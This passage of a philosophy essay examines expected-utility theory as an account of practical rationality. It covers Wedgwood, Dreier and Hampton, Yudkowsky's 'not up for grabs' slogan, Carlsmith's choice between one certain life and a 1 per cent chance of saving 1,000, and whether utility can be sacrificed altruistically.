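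It is hard to say what kind of goodness an agent should maximise. Wedgwood grants that for any ordinary good, it seems reasonable to take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201. He therefore proposes a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", designed for a theory on which rational people maximise its expectation. This is very close to how von Neumann and Morgenstern "practically defined" utility. If that were all we knew about choiceworthiness, the woman with forty years to live couldn't use it to decide about the treatment, because she would first have to know whether her caution was reasonable. Wedgwood adds that an option's choiceworthiness depends on what else is available and that choiceworthiness may leave some options unranked, but he admits that much remains to be worked out.

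### Whether decision theory is a theory of reasons

James Dreier is more hopeful about basing practical rationality on preferences. In *Rational preference* (1996), he asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to explain practical rationality, and holds that if Humeans are right, the theory must be a very large part of their account. If reason can't criticise a person's ultimate aims, it can do little more than require her to pursue them coherently, and the axioms are the most developed account of what that involves. Dreier's rule for distinguishing outcomes fits the Humean view because it depends on what the agent actually prefers, not on what it is reasonable to prefer.

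Jean Hampton thought that expected-utility theory fails as a theory of reason. Her paper *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994) finds two very different accounts of what the theory represents. For Gauthier, it expresses the idea that reason's only role is to serve an agent's ends. On a view that Savage suggests, it describes the form of our reasoning and isn't about means and ends.

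Even if utility expresses an agent's ends, it isn't obvious that taking suitable means to them requires maximising expected utility, though Thoma notes that the requirement sounds natural. When a person knows which act will achieve her end, taking the means is simply doing that act. When she doesn't know, we need to say what taking the means requires. Averaging is a substantive answer to that question, as Buchak points out, and Bob, who squares probabilities, gives a different one.

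In *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), a chapter of her book on reason, Hampton argues that some violations of the axioms seem so reasonable that expected utility theory fails as an account of how to pursue one's ends. She thinks it fails because its structure is "too consequentialist". The case of the parent with one car to give away makes this plausible, since a theory that values acts only by their outcomes can respect her concern for fairness only if we count the coin toss as part of the outcome.

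In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton also claims, more generally, that no one can make sense of instrumental reasons without appealing to some objective authority. Suppose a man wants to cross a river, knows that the bridge is the only way over, and has nothing against bridges, but stays where he is. A Humean will call him irrational. If he asks why he should take the means to his ends, it won't help to answer that he wants to take them, because perhaps he doesn't.

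The same question applies to the axioms. *Pinpointing Utility* answers that we have a strong intuition that our preferences ought to be consistent, which we must weigh against our other intuitions. It also asks whether removing an inconsistency gets rid of rubbish or loses valuable information. This answer gives no reason for consistency to someone who lacks the intuition. A formalist who says that such a person should be consistent anyway has accepted one requirement that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. She then needs to explain why she doesn't accept others, such as that nobody should prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

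### "Not up for grabs"

*VNM expected utility theory* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky introduces his preference for living forever by writing that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He is objecting to changing one's values to suit a theorem. The obvious reply is that a utility function only records preferences, so if anything should be protected from such changes, it is the preferences.

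It matters whether an agent's preferences or its utility function is beyond dispute. In the same passage, Yudkowsky says that he loves life "without limit or upper bound", but the preference between gambles that he goes on to state also fits a bounded utility function. If only his preferences are beyond dispute, this preference doesn't show that his utility is unbounded. His love of life could by itself show that his utility is unbounded only if utility measures how much he loves life, which is the substantive reading.

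An agent's preferences also can't all be beyond dispute. If none of the muddled traveller's circular preferences is open to revision, he can't obey the axioms. Methuselah's case is less clear-cut, because his preferences conflict only with Savage's stronger axioms, and he could reject one of those instead. Under a sensible version of the slogan, nobody may overrule a person's preferences merely because they are odd, but the person may still have to revise preferences that conflict with one another.

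### One life for certain, or a thousand at 1 per cent

Carlsmith's main example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. The long-run argument for choosing by the average is no help to a person who will face the choice only once.

Suppose a doctor judges that saving 1,000 people is a thousand times as good as saving one, but prefers saving one person for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If she should maximise expected good, her preference conflicts with her judgement. She can take the gamble, revise her view of what the lives are worth, or deny that she should maximise expected good. A formalist sees no conflict so far. The doctor's preference implies that saving 1,000 people has less than a hundred times the utility of saving one (with saving nobody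 at zero), and her judgement of worth isn't about utility, though it can still lead her to reconsider her preference.

Carlsmith tries to change the preference by comparing it with others. Suppose she is indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many. She can then exchange one certain life for a coin toss that saves two, those two for a further toss that saves four, and so on. After seven tosses she has about a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128 people, which by her own preferences is as good as saving one for certain. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that.

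She can avoid this by asking for better terms at each toss. Suppose she will swap a certain rescue for a coin toss only if the toss could save at least three times as many lives. Her choices then fit a utility function equal to the number of lives raised to the power 0.63. A thousand lives have about 78 times the utility of one, so a 1 per cent chance of saving them is worth less than one certain life, and she can refuse the gamble without violating any axiom. But she must also save 100 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 290. If she finds that hard to accept, she has a reason to change her mind about the gamble.

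Another of Carlsmith's arguments uses an urn with a hundred numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. If we arrange to save one of them, Bob, on ball 2 instead, his chance of survival stays the same, so this seems to make things neither better nor worse. We can move others in the same way until every ball saves ten people. The gamble is then a certainty of saving ten, which is better than saving one.

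The cautious doctor will object to the first move. By her utility function, moving Bob from the ball that saves everyone to a ball that saves nobody is an improvement, since it makes her more likely to save someone. But it isn't better for Bob or anybody else, so she has to explain why it matters. If she answers that she would hate to have saved no one, she is giving her own feelings a lot of weight in a choice where gambling makes every person ten times as likely to live, provided the one certain survivor is picked at random.

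She might also say that she values one life more than a thousand, which would make the certain rescue maximise her utility. Carlsmith asks whether she really does. Inventing a preference may save her from being called irrational, but it doesn't help the things she actually cares about.

These arguments favour the gamble, but they don't show that the judgement of worth is exactly right. *Pinpointing Utility* treats it as a shortcut to assume that an even chance of saving twice as many people is always as good as a certain rescue. One can keep the assumption until a case turns up in which one rejects what it implies. One such case is the chain of tosses, which Carlsmith points out leads to fanaticism, like the devil's trades, if it can always be extended. This is one reason he is interested in bounded utility. The doctor can accept seven tosses and refuse the seventieth. She would then be keeping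 her judgement of worth for a thousand lives but revising it, or her willingness to average it, where the numbers are astronomical.

### What an altruist can sacrifice

Suppose a woman gives her brother her only ticket to a concert that she badly wanted to hear. It is tempting to say that she has sacrificed some of her utility for his. *VNM expected utility theory* calls a sacrifice of this kind a contradiction. Her utility function represents what she prefers when she has taken everything into account, including her brother's pleasure. If she prefers to give him the ticket, then giving it away has the higher expected utility for her. If she preferred on balance to keep it and gave it away regardless, her act would be a lapse, like losing one's nerve. (A behaviourist who identifies preference with choice can't allow even that.)

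She can sacrifice her welfare. Her evening is worse than it would have been, and her brother's is better. She can know this, mind it, and still prefer this outcome. In their introduction to *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a volume of essays for Gauthier, Morris and Ripstein make the general point that the interests the theory works with are always the interests of a self, but need not be interests *in* oneself.

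A cynic who argues that everyone is selfish, because every rational person maximises her own utility, therefore confuses two meanings of "utility". The argument works only if "utility" means the agent's own good, but rational people need not maximise utility in that sense. For the same reason, the substantive reading must specify what utility measures. If it measures how strongly the woman wants each outcome, it includes what she wants for her brother. She can sacrifice utility if it measures only how good each outcome is for her, but to maximise it she would have to keep the ticket.

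Adding up utilities across a group raises a similar problem. *VNM expected utility theory* describes a group whose members each report utilities for the options. The figures are rescaled so that everyone's have the same average and spread, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. If they are choosing a charity, the decision may not affect their own welfare at all. The rescaling distributes influence over the decision. A member who lets the others' figures count double gives up some of that influence, but she may lose no welfare, and if she prefers to defer to them, she loses no utility either.
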